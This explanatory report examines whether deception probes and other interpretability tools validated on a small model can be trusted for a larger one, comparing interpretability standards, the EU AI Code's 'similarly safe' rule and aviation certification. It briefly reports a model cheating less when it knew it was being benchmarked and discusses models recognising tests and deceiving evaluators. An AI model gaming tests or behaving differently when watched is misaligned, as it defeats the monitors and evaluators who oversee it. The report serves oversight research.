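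In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state whether a claim about a model's behavior is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test or otherwise challenge them, and describe what would follow if they were false. Suppose the company removes the probe's direction and the model lies as often as before. The company can conclude that the model doesn't use the information in that direction only if it assumes that it removed all of that information, because the model could have stored the same information elsewhere.

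Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section listing such assumptions. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but the people who checked that set worked from abstracts and basic publication details, so it adds little evidence about the full papers. Lin and Liu's proposal does not require any test on a second model, but it could still be useful there because the company would have to write down its assumption that deception looks similar in both models and say what result would count against it.

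In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, criticisms and partial results that don't fit in a paper. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third that later found both partly right. The platform would help researchers develop guidelines for checking evidence, such as testing a method on randomized models and on unfamiliar data.

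The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them. A company relying on a probe's earlier validation could then learn when that validation had become doubtful. But Lan and colleagues do not yet have a community of users, and they leave open how to check results on frontier models, where exhaustive testing would take too much computing power.

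Only one of the proposals makes comparison across models part of its main procedure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to set out principles for moving from an observation to an explanation. Two of these principles are to distinguish information a model contains from information it uses, and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. They give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once when researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain, and ablating part of a model can mislead in the same way.

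Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays the same across training, tasks, model sizes and implementations. They cite Tigges and colleagues' finding that a circuit's steps can persist while the attention heads performing them change. For the invented case, this suggests describing deception at a level that could hold in both models, instead of expecting a particular direction or layer to match. Hu and colleagues don't say how many models researchers would have to study, or how closely the results would have to agree, before relying on them in the next model.

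Barez and colleagues offer the most detailed measurements. They propose judging a method by whether it identifies the right components, how much of the behavior it explains, how stable its results are, whether the components really cause the behavior, and whether people can use the explanation. One of their measures of causation is

specificity = |effect on the target behavior| / sum of |effects| on all the behaviors tested

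Suppose removing the probe's direction changes deception by 6 points and two unrelated behaviors by 1 point each. Specificity is then 6/8, or 0.75. If there were eight unrelated behaviors and each changed by 1 point, specificity would fall to 6/14, or about 0.43, even though the effect on deception is the same. The company would therefore have to test the same behaviors on both models to compare their specificity scores.

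| Proposal | Main requirement | Transfer to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims | Not covered |
| Lin and Liu | Stated assumptions behind causal claims | Not covered, but could be a stated assumption |
| Lan and colleagues | Shared guidelines and continuous review | Frontier models left as an open problem |
| Hu and colleagues | Explanations that hold across conditions | Covered in principle, without a pass mark |
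| Barez and colleagues | Measurements on five dimensions | Covered only for checkpoints of one model |

The stability measures from Barez and colleagues include consistency between checkpoints, which would help with the minor update. They do not cover a move to a different model, which the survey discusses mainly as an open problem, especially for architectures other than transformers. All five proposals could improve the company's tests on the large model, but none provides a rule for deciding when results from the small model are enough.

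### The EU's rule on similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already includes a rule for when one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is similar enough to another to need less scrutiny. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance for developers on complying with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

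The rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, starts with a "safe reference model". This model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The company must also know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

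A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
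- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is higher.

The company has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. In return, independent outside experts don't need to evaluate a similar model for that risk, and the company might not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

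With the small model as the reference, the trillion-parameter model would almost certainly fail the second condition, because it would score higher on the benchmarks. The updated version from the previous example would probably pass with the pre-update version as the reference.

But the rule can't show whether a probe will work. If a company replaced a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same scores and risks, the new model might qualify as similarly safe, but a probe fitted to the old one would need replacing. Conversely, a short round of training might raise a model's scores on dangerous tasks enough that it no longer qualified, while barely affecting a deception probe.

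The third condition also depends on what the company knows. A company that has barely examined its model will know of few differences, which is why the safety margin matters. The FAA's burden of proof is clearer, because a manufacturer must justify any claim that a structure is not new.

Some parts of the rule would still be useful in a standard for interpretability tools. The European Commission specifies that comparisons between models refer to a single version of each, so evidence about an early snapshot would not automatically count for the released model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, which seems to prevent a company from relying on a long chain of similar models in which it tested only the first. A standard for probes could also copy the six-month deadline, though six months is a long time to rely on a monitor whose validation has failed.

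### Limits of the aviation comparison

The FAA's basic requirement for proof of strength, unchanged since the early 1940s, is that a manufacturer cover every critical loading condition. Engineers can calculate what those conditions are, but AI developers have no agreed list of the conversations most likely to make a model lie or a probe fail. Engineers can also test a wing at its ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the greatest expected force. AI developers have no equivalent test, because nobody can increase the pressure on a model to lie by a set factor.

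Stress analysis also lets engineers calculate how a new wing will behave before they build it. The company in the invented case has only a test of a different model, and no established theory for using that test to make predictions about the new one. This is closest to the FAA's "test only" approach, in which the tests have to cover all the critical loads. Without an agreed list of the equivalent conditions for AI models, the company can't show that its tests cover them.

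Scaling curves come closest to such a theory. At the slowest rate of improvement Wu and Wei measured in any model family, going from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters would reduce a probe's error to about 60% of its original value, and at the fastest rate to about 15%. The company's forecast would therefore vary by a factor of four even before the company accounted for differences in architecture and training.

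Unlike a wing, a model can also behave differently because it is in a test. Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when it read that its task came from a benchmark. If a model recognizes the company's staged lies as tests, its activations may differ from those during a real lie, and the probe's score may not apply outside the tests. The EU's Code requires evaluators to minimize the risk that a model deceives them, but current methods can't rule out such deception.

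In other ways, testing an AI model is easier than testing an airplane. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and return to the original after every intervention, whereas a wing that breaks in a test can't be reused. They can record any activation and change one without directly altering the others. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so they don't have to allow for the variation between specimens that lengthens fatigue tests of composites.

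One of the main reasons for accepting analysis in place of a test is that testing alone is impractical for a whole airplane. That reason is weaker for a probe, because fitting and testing one on a new model can be quick. Goyal and colleagues needed only 100 labeled conversations to train lie detectors that worked well on the kind of lie used in training. A company that already has labeled conversations and access to its model's activations would therefore have little excuse for relying on the small model's results.

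The argument is weaker for methods that try to explain a model in more detail. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, help researchers trace circuits. Barez and colleagues report that training them for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider the method impractical for frontier models. Researchers who want such explanations may have to study smaller models, and their findings would then be hypotheses about the larger ones.

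Tests that need few resources also help only people who can run them. Under the EU's Code, evaluation teams should get access to a model's activations where appropriate, and enough time to test it, for example 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators are entitled to the same, but a company doesn't have to appoint any for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. If the company appoints none and keeps the model's parameters private, outsiders would have no way to check whether its old probe still works.
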